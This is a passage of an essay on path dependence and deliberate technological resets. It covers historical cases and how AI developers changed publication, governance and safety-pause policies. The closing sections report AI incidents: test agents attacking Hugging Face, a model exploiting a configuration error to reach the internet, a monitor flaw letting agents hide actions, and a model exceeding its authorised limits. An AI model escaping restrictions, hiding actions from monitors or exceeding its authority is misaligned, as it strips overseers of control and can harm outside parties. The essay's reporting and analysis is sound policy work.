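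Chips developed for video games gave neural networks the computing power they had lacked. A graphics chip draws a scene by doing similar arithmetic for many pixels at once, and in 2007 Nvidia released software that made it much easier to use its chips for other purposes. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, of the University of Toronto, trained a network on 1.2 million photographs in five or six days, using two gaming cards. The network's five best guesses missed the correct label for 15.3 per cent of the images in that year's ImageNet contest, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. Within about two years, nearly all the leading entrants were using the same kind of network.

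The transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, suits the same chips. Google researchers introduced it in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Earlier networks usually read a sentence one word at a time, with each step waiting for the one before. In training, a transformer processes all the words at once, which keeps the chip's parallel circuits busy. It also translated more accurately than its rivals, so its fit with the hardware was not the only reason it succeeded.

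At a rough estimate, deep learning would probably have arrived several years later, rather than several decades later, without the graphics chips made for video games. Rajat Raina and colleagues at Stanford reported in 2009 that a graphics chip trained some large networks up to 70 times faster than a dual-core processor. A factor of 70 is about six doublings, so if processors doubled in speed every two years, they would have needed 12 years to catch up. But Victor Lee and colleagues at Intel found in 2010 that carefully written programs for ordinary processors reduced the average gap to a factor of 2.5, or less than three years. The two teams tested different programs, though, and Intel had a commercial interest in ordinary processors. A rich company could also have avoided some of the delay by buying more processors. In 2012 Google trained a large network on 16,000 ordinary processor cores.

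Dafoe thinks deep learning's breakthrough could not have come much earlier than it did, and probably would not have come much later. The mathematical ideas existed early but weren't practical until computing became cheap. After that, any doctoral student could experiment with them, so somebody would probably have noticed before long how useful they were. Krizhevsky, a graduate student with two gaming cards, fits this description.

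Hooker and Heilbroner both mention Charles Babbage's mechanical computer, which he designed before industry could build it. Heilbroner sees such delays as part of a fixed sequence. Hooker sees them as a matter of luck, because the chips that made neural networks practical came from an industry with no interest in AI. Their views differ in practice on whether some other approach lost because nobody had built the right chip for it. Hooker's example is Hinton's capsule network, which runs inefficiently on chips made for standard networks. This example has the same weakness as the argument about nuclear reactors, since nobody knows how well capsule networks would perform on hardware that suited them.

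Recurrent networks, which read one word at a time, offer a better test because researchers have returned to them. In 2023 Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced Mamba, a recurrent design that can be trained in parallel on graphics chips. In their own tests, a version with about 3 billion adjustable numbers matched transformers twice its size. Several developers have since built models that combine the two designs. The older recurrent networks therefore seem to have lost out to transformers partly because they were poorly suited to the chips, and researchers fixed part of that problem within a few years without new hardware.

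### A narrower field

*A Narrowing of AI Research?* (2020), by Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos, found that the diversity of topics in AI preprints had stagnated in recent years. Research involving companies was less diverse and more influential than academic research, and it concentrated on deep-learning methods that need a lot of data and computing power. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in 2023 that industry's share of the largest AI models had risen from 11 per cent in 2010 to 96 per cent in 2021. Both sets of data end before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, after which spending on language models grew enormously.

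Bernard Koch and David Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, attribute the narrowing of AI research to benchmarks, the standard tests on which research groups compete for the best score. American funding agencies promoted benchmarks from the 1980s to check whether their money was producing results. Deep learning did extremely well on them once researchers had enough data and fast enough chips. Methods with other merits, such as being easy to understand, gained little because benchmarks didn't measure those merits.

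*The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (Mabrok, 2026) describes pressures that narrow any science. Doctoral students spend years mastering existing methods, reviewers trained in those methods are sceptical of radical alternatives, and grant applicants can more easily show that established work is feasible. Mabrok concludes that science has almost certainly settled on frameworks worse than others it could have found. Most researchers know these pressures, but the conclusion relies on better frameworks that mostly don't exist yet. Researchers may concentrate on one method because these pressures keep them there or because it works better, and we cannot tell which by counting topics.

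### What could still change, and how quickly?

Training methods change fastest. OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. By the end of February 2025, Google, DeepSeek, xAI and Anthropic had released reasoning models too. These companies already had the chips, staff and underlying neural networks, and customers typed questions as before, so hardly anyone faced a switching cost.

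Software takes longer to change because people have to rewrite programs and learn new tools. Google's TensorFlow was the leading toolkit for building neural networks when Facebook released PyTorch in early 2017. Horace He's *The State of Machine Learning Frameworks in 2019* found that most of the main-conference papers that named either toolkit already used PyTorch. Companies already running products on TensorFlow switched more slowly. Nvidia's programming software is harder to leave because many other tools depend on it.

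Agents that write software could strengthen or weaken path dependence. In *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, Schieferdecker (2026) expects new path dependencies as AI systems take over more software production, because control over those systems becomes strategically important. But an agent that could reliably translate programs from one chip's software to another's would make it easier to switch away from Nvidia.

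Developing a new chip takes a few years and a large budget. Google took 15 months to design its first AI chip and install it in its data centres, and it now trains its Gemini models on its own chips. A rich company can therefore escape dependence on Nvidia. But this doesn't make it easier to move away from neural networks, because Google's chips are also designed for multiplying large tables of numbers. A method that ran ten times less efficiently on such chips would have to be more than ten times better in other respects to compete, unless somebody built hardware for it.

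*Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) puts the four companies' planned investment at 77 per cent above the previous year's. Much of it is for AI data centres, though the total includes other things, such as Amazon's warehouses. Companies typically write off servers over five or six years, so the chips they bought in 2026 will have little book value by about 2032, and the chips alone would not tie companies to one AI method for much longer than that.

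Buildings, power stations and grid connections last for decades, but the owner of a data centre can fill it with different chips when the present ones wear out. These investments therefore commit companies more to computing on a huge scale than to any one algorithm. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) lists path dependence among the ways in which AI's environmental harms may grow. It cites estimates that the cost of training the leading models has risen about 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and a McKinsey projection that world demand for data centres will rise from about 60 gigawatts in 2023 to between 171 and 219 in 2030. Changing the plans for this capacity is cheaper than changing power stations that have already been built. Dafoe makes the related point that choices matter most at the start of a large investment in infrastructure.

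Researchers can apply existing skills to a new method more easily than a field can rebuild skills it has lost. Computer vision researchers took up neural networks within two or three years of the 2012 result because they could use much of what they already knew. Going back to an abandoned approach is harder once its specialists have retired and universities have stopped teaching it. A new doctoral student needs several years to become an expert and may not find a supervisor.

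Investors can change their minds in a day. On 27 January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable reasoning model, Nvidia lost 17 per cent of its market value, or nearly 600 billion dollars. Yet the large technology companies later increased their spending. A longer loss of confidence would stop many planned data centres. It would also put many chips on the market at low prices, making it cheaper for others to continue with deep learning.

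Through all of the rapid changes, developers kept training large neural networks on parallel chips. They can replace a training method in months, but we have no recent case of the whole field leaving its basic approach, and no good way to estimate how long that would take.

### Bound to arrive, free to be made safe differently

Some AI safety researchers think deep learning was much harder to avoid than the form their own field took. On this view, AI researchers would eventually have converged on something like today's methods because they could see which systems performed better. AI safety was young and small and had little clear feedback about which of its ideas were right, so a few people's interests could influence what everyone else worked on. Much of the early work concerned idealised agents and unusual theories of rational choice, and we can easily imagine a field that borrowed more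 from aviation safety or computer security.

The contrast is plausible but untested, and at least one lock-in that these researchers feared did not happen. Some of them worried that developers would get used to writing a system's goal, or reward, by hand and patching faults as they appeared. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method that learned the reward from people's judgements about which of two behaviours was better. By 2022 OpenAI was using this approach to make language models follow instructions, and it spread quickly because it also made the models more useful to customers. With reasoning models, developers have partly gone back to rewards that a program can check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct.

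Competition may therefore also favour the safety methods that improve the product. Dafoe considers it very important to develop safety technologies early, which he compares to inventing the seat belt before the car, but he doubts that people can often do it. They would need to find two workable paths, one of which the market was neglecting, and then predict where each would lead.

### Who gains from talk of inevitability?

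The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large technology companies, argues that talk of an unavoidable race with China benefits American AI firms by bringing them government support and letting them present regulation as a threat to the national interest. The institute says opponents of regulation used the race as one of their main arguments against a federal data protection law, a package of antitrust reforms in 2022 and a bill on AI accountability. Dotson (2015) extends an older criticism, that technological determinism is undemocratic, to Silicon Valley's talk of "permissionless innovation". If citizens believe that a technology will come whatever they do, they have little reason to deliberate about it.

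Dafoe replies that people who want to influence history need an accurate picture of what they can change. They waste their effort if competition fully offsets it. Dafoe is director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, which may benefit from this view, but he published the theory several years before joining the company. The rivalry also has effects the companies would not have chosen. The AI Now Institute itself reports that American limits on chip exports cut Nvidia and Oracle off from a large market and left both firms deeply unhappy.

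Governments and companies do compete over AI, and they would do so even if nobody called it a race. But that competition supports only the broad prediction that somebody will build more capable systems if those systems bring large advantages. It doesn't follow that a particular company must build them by a particular date, or that a data protection law would make the United States lose its lead. Anyone who uses the race as an argument against a rule has to show how much that rule would slow development, and whether rivals could exploit the delay.

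Expectations can also keep a race going. If every developer invests because it expects the others to, they can get locked into a pace that all of them think is too fast. An agreement might change their incentives if each developer could check that the others were keeping to it, but telling one company that it has a choice will not change that company's incentives.

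## When have established technologies and practices been changed quickly on purpose?

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that people can control a new technology fairly easily but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are apparent, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow". He advised societies to keep several technical options open and to prefer systems made of many small units over those made of a few huge ones, so that mistakes would be easier to correct. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, point out that later writers often cite this dilemma but neglect his remedies.

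Experience since 1980 suggests that the dilemma is real but less severe than it sounds. According to the law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks*, regulators can often foresee the harms of a new product because they come from familiar materials. For example, chemists already know what exhaust gases do, even if the engine that emits them is new. Control can even become easier with time. As cars multiply, it gets harder to deny that their exhaust matters, and arguments about whether cleaner engines are feasible encourage engineers to build them. Control is hardest when scientists discover that a substance already in wide use does harm in a way nobody knew about.

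The historian Thomas Hughes developed a related idea, technological momentum, in *Networks of Power* (1983), a history of electricity supply. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) explains that he studied power companies, banks, factories and machines as parts of one system. Such systems tend to absorb their surroundings as they grow. *Momentum*, an essay on the idea, gives the example of large companies that buy their suppliers and try to control their workers' unions. Hughes used the idea to take a position between technological determinism and the view that society shapes technology. According to *Does Technology Drive History?*, he thought social explanations work best for young systems and determinism becomes more plausible as systems age.

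Unlike momentum, Collingridge's dilemma depends on ignorance of a technology's harms. If scientists published a complete list of those harms on the day the technology went on sale, the dilemma would disappear, because people could act while the technology was still easy to change. But if they didn't act, the system would still gather momentum as more people came to depend on it for their work or profits.

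### A railway gauge and a side of the road

On 31 May 1886, railways across the southern United States stopped their trains and began narrowing 13,000 miles of track from 5 feet to 4 feet 9 inches, close enough to the national standard of 4 feet 8.5 inches for trains to run on both. The work took 36 hours, but it followed a lot of preparation, as Gross (2019) shows in *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility*.

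The South's separate gauge had become more expensive as its trade with the rest of the country grew. Where the gauges met, steam hoists lifted the wagons so that workers could swap the wheels underneath. The mismatched wagons then damaged the track and could tip over on curves. Two large railways linking the South to the Midwest converted in 1881 and 1885, which put pressure on their competitors and showed them how to do it. In July 1885, the remaining companies decided to convert the following year, and in February 1886, they fixed the gauge and the date. Crews spent the last few weeks preparing the track and altering some of the engines and wagons. On the day itself, they mainly had to move one rail three inches inwards.

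None of these railways could have gained much by converting alone. Even one on the border would only have moved the break from one end of its track to the other. But most of them belonged to the Southern Railway & Steamship Association, a cartel that had fixed freight rates since 1875. They could agree on a plan at its meetings, and its high rates allowed them to recover the cost, which Gross puts at 1.2 million dollars or more. One railway spent about 1.6 times as much on converting as the breaks of gauge had directly cost it each year, so it would have recovered the cost in under two years.

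Gross suggests that without the cartel, or mergers in its place, the conversion might not have happened then or on that scale. Other American regions had already abandoned their own gauges by the early 1880s, so the cartel probably explains the speed of the change better than the change itself. The cartel also kept most of the gains. On the shortest routes, rail traffic rose by about half and steamship traffic fell by nearly a third, but freight rates did not fall, and total shipments grew no faster than on the long routes that the change hardly affected.

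Sweden took much longer to decide to switch from driving on the left to driving on the right. Its neighbours Norway, Denmark and Finland drove on the right, and most Swedish cars had the steering wheel on the left, which made overtaking awkward. In an advisory referendum in 1955, 83 per cent of voters rejected a switch. Car ownership and cross-border traffic kept growing, and in May 1963 parliament voted to switch anyway.

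A national commission then spent four years preparing. Road crews had about 360,000 signs to change, and towns redesigned junctions and moved bus stops. Buses had their doors on what would become the wrong side, so operators bought about 1,000 new ones and the government paid to convert some 8,000 others, which was the largest cost. At 4.50 a.m. on Sunday 3 September 1967, every vehicle still on the road had to stop, cross to the right and wait until 5 o'clock. There were 125 reported traffic accidents on the Monday, compared with 130 to 198 on previous Mondays. Motor insurance claims fell by about 40 per cent at first but returned to normal within six weeks, presumably because drivers had stopped being so careful.

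Like the railways' conversion, Sweden's switch to driving on the right had to happen all at once, because a road is far more dangerous when only some drivers have switched sides than when none have. The final step took a few hours, but the Swedish government needed more than four years to prepare for it.

### Refrigerators and petrol

Thomas Midgley, an engineer and chemist at General Motors in the 1920s, led the development of both leaded petrol and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases later used in refrigerators and spray cans. Governments phased out CFCs much more quickly than leaded petrol, although scientists discovered the danger of CFCs much later.

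In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. *Social Control of Technological Risks* treats CFCs as one of its hard cases because nobody had previously suspected this. The United States banned most CFC spray cans from 1978, which was fairly easy because manufacturers had cheap alternatives. Refrigeration had no ready substitute for CFCs, though, and by the early 1980s DuPont, the largest producer, had mostly stopped looking for one because it no longer expected further regulation.

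In the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, governments agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the late 1990s. In 1990 and 1992 they tightened the agreement into a complete phase-out, with a deadline of 1996 for rich countries and 2010 for developing countries. The deadlines guaranteed a market for new refrigerants, so chemical companies developed them. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that hadn't joined, and rich countries paid into a fund that helped developing countries convert their factories.

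In 2018, scientists monitoring the atmosphere reported that the level of one banned gas, CFC-11, was falling more slowly than expected. Other researchers traced much of the excess emissions to eastern China, and emissions dropped again after the authorities there cracked down. The ban survived this large violation partly because chemists could detect the gas in the air without first finding the factories.

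Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923. The lead additive stopped engines from knocking, but within two years several workers who made it had died of lead poisoning. The companies selling it suspended sales in 1925 while a government committee investigated. Public health doctors warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison city dwellers, but the committee found no good grounds for a ban, and sales resumed in 1926. For decades afterwards, companies with an interest in lead paid for most of the research into its safety.

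The United States Environmental Protection Agency began to phase lead out of petrol in 1973. The spread of catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases, helped most because lead ruins them. From 1975, most new American cars had a converter, and each one sold added to the demand for unleaded petrol. Even so, the agency had to wait for refineries to adapt and old cars to wear out, and leaded petrol remained legal for road vehicles until 1996. In 2021, Algeria became the last country to stop selling it, and many small aircraft still use leaded fuel.

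Collingridge's dilemma explains only a small part of this delay. Doctors recognised the danger within two years, when few drivers depended on leaded petrol, and engineers already knew that alcohol could prevent knocking. But the doctors had no proof that exhaust fumes were harmful, and no power to make the companies wait until someone had looked for that proof.

| Reset | Decision time | Implementation time | Survival time by 2026 |
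|---|---|---|---|
| Southern US railway gauge | 7 months from the first joint decision to a fixed date | 4 months | 140 years |
| Driving on the right in Sweden | 8 years from the referendum | 4 years | 59 years |
| CFCs | 13 years from the first warning to the treaty | 8 years in rich countries, 22 in developing ones | 30 years in rich countries, 16 in developing ones |
| Leaded petrol in US road vehicles | 48 years from the 1925 inquiry | 22 years | 30 years |

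As with the Great Western Railway, the decision times depend on when we start counting. If the Southern railways' decision began with the first major conversion in 1881, it took about five years instead of seven months. The implementation times are easier to compare. Removing lead from American petrol took nearly three times as long as phasing out CFCs in rich countries.

These changes have lasted for different reasons. Once every Swede drove on the right, no driver could gain by going back to the left, so lock-in now protects the new rule just as it once protected the old one. The same is true of the Southern railways' gauge. But a factory can profit by making CFCs illegally, so the ban on them lasts only as long as somebody enforces it.

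### Agreeing not to go ahead

People can also hold back a technology before it becomes established. They then have no old equipment to replace, but they may have to keep holding it back for as long as it remains attractive.

In July 1974, American scientists led by Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape the laboratory. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975, about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safeguards that matched the risk, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health turned these proposals into rules for the research it funded,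 and it relaxed them as evidence of safety accumulated.

The moratorium lasted seven months. *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes this kind of control over research to the way scientists work. They depended on public money, which funding agencies could refuse, and the field was small enough for its members to know one another and discuss the risks in detail. Their knowledge of those risks was much weaker than their control over the research. The experiments went ahead and nothing terrible happened, but according to the article, the scientists could have either judged the danger well or been lucky. The case is also a very mild test of restraint, since researchers gave up less than a year of work and biotechnology companies were selling insulin from modified bacteria by the early 1980s.

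The norm against editing human genomes in ways that children inherit has had to last longer. In 2015, the organisers of an international summit on gene editing declared that it would be irresponsible to go ahead until scientists had resolved the safety problems and there was broad agreement in society. Many countries also banned it. In November 2018, the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whom he had edited as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and in 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

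Neither the norm nor the law prevented He's experiment, and nobody intervened in time, although several foreign scientists knew something of his plans. Embryo editing can be done in private, so a violation is harder to notice than a driver staying on the left after Sweden switched to the right. He's breach did not lead other scientists to do the same, though, and China has since made such experiments a specific crime. The norm now also faces commercial pressure. In 2025, the American start-up Preventive announced that it had raised nearly $30 million to study whether heritable editing can be safe.

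The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* at AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looks for cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it would harm others. Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at the group, has examined geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers to see whether a vaccine works. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* also lists CFCs and the genetic engineering of humans as plausible cases that the group has not yet investigated.

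One form of geoengineering would cool the planet by scattering particles high in the atmosphere. In AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, Rick Korzekwa estimates that this could bring benefits of 1 to 10 trillion dollars a year and would cost about a thousandth as much. Climate scientists long treated the subject as taboo. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006, the number of papers on it grew more than twentyfold in two years. Opponents have still stopped even small outdoor experiments, partly by arguing that nobody has shown the method to be safe, although its safety is difficult to show without experiments.

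Restraint can therefore reinforce itself, just as adoption does when it brings increasing returns. Korzekwa describes the same effect in nuclear power, where each doubling of capacity at first made new plants cheaper to build. From about 1970, public opposition and stricter regulation led companies to build fewer plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply and safely. Nuclear power stayed expensive, which gave companies another reason not to build it.

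The main obstacle to challenge trials was the boards that review the ethics of medical research. People will blame a board for approving a trial that harms someone, but hardly anyone will blame it for the deaths that a faster trial would have prevented. The first challenge trial for Covid-19 took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines tested in the ordinary way.

### Was there much to gain?

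Korzekwa thinks the main reason to doubt his own cases is that holding back is easy when nobody stands to make much money or win a war. The world would have gained enormously from having Covid vaccines two months earlier, but Pfizer and Moderna might have earned little extra, because people would still have wanted the vaccines later. Much of the benefit of nuclear power is cleaner air, which an electricity company cannot charge for. An estimated value in the trillions can therefore greatly overstate any particular company's incentive.

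Matthijs Maas answers this objection with military examples in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). By his count, governments started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up weapons designed to spread radioactive dust, and a treaty ended the kind of weather modification the United States had used in the Vietnam War. Nuclear-powered aircraft never went into service, and the physicist Edward Teller's proposed bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, was never built.

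These cases show that governments do not build every weapon they can imagine, but most are weak evidence that governments will give up one they badly want. Teller's bomb would have had no sensible target. Nuclear aircraft were expensive and dangerous, and by the time they might have worked, long-range missiles could do the job better. Maas attributes many of the decisions to cost, bureaucratic rivalry or a belief that the technology would not work, and says that moral concern, treaties or public pressure were decisive in only a few. The abandoned nuclear weapons programmes are the best evidence, because the bomb plainly worked and several of the countries faced real threats. But some, such as South Korea and Taiwan, gave up their programmes under American pressure while relying on the United States for protection, which partly substituted for a bomb of their own.

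Countries can also pretend to show restraint. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly ran the largest programme in history to make them, so it would have been a mistake in 1980 to count the ban as a success.

### What the quick changes had in common

In each of the quick resets, people had a usable substitute. Railways could adopt a national gauge, Swedes could copy their neighbours, and the makers of spray cans could use other propellants. Substitutes for CFCs in refrigerators arrived only after governments had set a deadline, so it may be enough for companies to be able to develop a replacement in time. But a substitute alone doesn't bring about a reset. Engineers knew that alcohol could replace lead in petrol half a century before the American government acted.

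It also helped that few people had to agree. Sweden's parliament could decide for millions of drivers, and a small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs. Change is much harder for farmers who want to control pests with predatory insects. As Puffert explains, chemical sprays drifting from neighbouring fields often make the method impossible, so a farmer may have to persuade everyone nearby to stop spraying. But having few companies involved can also make change harder. The few, well-organised makers of leaded petrol used their influence to keep it on sale.

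Participants need to be able to see whether the others are complying. Anybody could measure a railway track, and atmospheric scientists could detect CFC-11 from thousands of miles away. He Jiankui's experiment stayed secret for months because no one had a comparable way to observe it.

A fixed date matters most when a partial change is useless or dangerous, as it was for the railways and Swedish drivers. For CFCs, the date instead let companies know when their old product would become worthless. The date has to leave enough time to prepare. If Sweden had switched in the month parliament voted, bus passengers would have had to step out into traffic.

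People who would lose from a change resist it less if somebody pays them. The Swedish government paid to convert buses, and rich countries paid for factories in poorer ones. In the American South, the cartel kept rates steady, which spared the steamship companies a price war as they lost traffic to the railways. The subsidies that Liebowitz and Margolis proposed for winning over a technology's first users would work similarly. It also matters who pays, since having to compensate the owners of Britain's small coal wagons discouraged the railways from replacing them.

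This summary draws on a few famous cases, chosen largely because people remember them as successful, and is not a tested theory. To learn whether a condition matters, we would also need to know how often it was present when people tried a reset and failed. If nine out of ten quick resets had a fixed date, but eight out of ten failed attempts did too, we could infer very little about a new plan's chances from the fact that it had one. Nobody has assembled a representative list of attempts. Relying on famous cases can also make restraint look rarer than it is. Maas points out that people remember the weapons states built, while the ones they decided against end up in footnotes, if anyone recorded them at all.

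Comparing similar changes that went differently avoids some of this problem. On 1 January 1983, the ARPANET, the American military research network that grew into the internet, switched to the communication rules that the internet still uses. It connected a few hundred computers, and its managers could cut off any that had not converted. Most had converted by that day, and the rest followed within months. In the 1990s, engineers designed a new version of the addressing rules, IPv6, because internet addresses were going to run out. By then, thousands of independent companies ran the network. Nobody could set a date for all of them to switch, and they found ways to share the old addresses. Nearly three decades later, about half of Google's users connect with IPv6.

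## How quickly have AI companies changed their own rules?

The ARPANET's managers could set one date for everybody because they ran the network. A frontier developer has similar control over its own rules. Its leaders can adopt or drop a rule without asking other companies, so we should expect them to decide on and implement changes quickly. It is harder to predict how long a rule will last, because a company that keeps a burdensome rule may lose ground to rivals without one.

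### What companies publish

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of plausible text, but held back the full version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It first published a version less than a tenth of the size, then larger ones in May and August. OpenAI called this staged release an experiment and hoped other developers would consider doing the same. On 5 November it released the full model, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two graduate students at Brown University had already published their own copy, built with about $50,000 worth of computing.

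OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and described its training data. Its March 2023 report on GPT-4 left out both, along with the hardware and training method, citing competition and safety. This secrecy has lasted and spread. Under Anthropic's current safety framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), outside reviewers may not reveal a model's architecture, cost or size. A developer that went back to publishing these details on its own would help its rivals and get nothing in return, so the practice is locked in without anyone having to enforce it.

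OpenAI was more willing to change its policy on weights, the adjustable numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has a model's weights can run and modify it without the developer's permission. After GPT-2, OpenAI did not release the weights of another language model for more than five years. Meta began giving away the weights of its Llama models in 2023, and on 20 January 2025 DeepSeek did the same with its reasoning model. Eleven days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on this issue. OpenAI announced plans for an open-weight model at the end of March and released two on 5 August. Two days later, it launched GPT-5, its leading model at the time, without releasing the weights.

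### From non-profit to public benefit corporation

OpenAI's founders set it up as a non-profit in December 2015. In March 2019, OpenAI created a capped-profit company under the non-profit's control because it expected to need billions of dollars for computing and staff. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and any further profit would go to the non-profit.

OpenAI's non-profit board had legal authority over the company, but November 2023 showed how much this authority depended on the company's employees and largest investor. After the board dismissed Altman, nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

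In December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning the company into a public benefit corporation, a business whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The non-profit that controlled the company would hold shares but give up control. Investors wanted the change, and SoftBank could cut its planned investment from $40 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025. But the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, could have gone to court to stop the plan. After talks with them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the non-profit would stay in control, and it completed the restructuring on 28 October. The non-profit appoints the new company's directors and initially owned about 26 per cent of it. The restructuring also removed the cap on investors' profits.

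OpenAI's restructuring took ten months, and outside officials altered the result. Undoing it would probably be harder. In 2019, OpenAI could write a cap on investors' returns into its offer before anyone had invested, but to restore one now, it would have to persuade or compensate shareholders whose returns are unlimited.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023. Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels by how much harm they could do, with stricter safeguards against misuse and theft at each level. It pledged to pause training or delay release if it became able to build a more capable model before it could meet the safeguards for that model's level. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming British government proposals, Anthropic called this pledge "perhaps the most notable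 aspect" of its policy.

Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It would test for dangerous abilities every three months, and whenever the effective computing power behind a model had grown fourfold. The tests had a safety margin, so that a model would trigger a warning before it became dangerous. The board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic expected most changes to be small, but it could imagine loosening the rules substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe.

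Anthropic made several smaller changes before it gave up the pledge. In October 2024, it admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and it extended the interval between rounds from three months to six. In March 2025, it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had built models at the level below. On 14 May 2025, it decided that the third level's security did not have to withstand sophisticated insiders, arguing that the few employees capable of stealing a model did not add much to the risk. Eight days later, it put the third level's safeguards into effect. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still began with the pledge, a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

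Anthropic replaced this commitment on 24 February 2026. It explained the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), saying that the tests had been much less decisive than it had hoped. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. Longer studies took so long that better models were available by the time they finished. Anthropic also said that governments had acted slowly and that no company acting alone could achieve the security needed at the highest levels.

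The new policy makes Anthropic's conduct depend on its rivals. The company promises to delay a highly capable model until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If all the competitors at that level can make such an argument, Anthropic promises to match their safeguards and to delay until it does. Neither promise applies if even one close rival can't make that argument, which is when the 2023 pledge would have put Anthropic at the greatest disadvantage. The company argues that if careful developers stop while careless ones carry on, the careless ones will set the pace. In April 2026, it added that it remained free to pause in other circumstances.

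Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He conceded that readers could easily have thought the company was binding itself permanently. The board did have the power to change the policy from the beginning, but ordinary commercial competition is very different from the emergency Anthropic described in 2023, so people had reason to take the pledge as firm.

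The pledge lasted 29 months, but that is weak evidence of how well it would have held under pressure. Anthropic reported that it had met the third level's requirements at reasonable cost, and as far as is publicly known, the pledge never forced it to stop training. The company rewrote the policy before reaching the levels at which it expected compliance to become very difficult.

The practice of publishing a safety framework has outlasted the pledge and spread to other companies. OpenAI published its first framework three months after Anthropic, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, these documents laid the foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But in April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic made its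 own commitments depend on competitors ten months later.

### Two pauses at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It used the time to strengthen its research environments and expand its monitoring. It also held back its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August.

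OpenAI kept some of the new measures after the pause. Staff are expected to stop any activity that sets off a serious security alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds 20 per cent to the computing used by the activities it covers. On 31 August, Anthropic similarly announced that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

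In September, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. On 20 September, OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models, saying it would resume when it was confident in its additional safeguards. It then had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. They found several ways to reach the internet, and OpenAI closed them. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

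On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported that in a pilot review earlier in the year they had found a flaw that would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two organisations had not verified this.

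OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release to the public in October, Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. The decision concerned one model and did not require OpenAI to change its rules.

### The promise to admit outsiders

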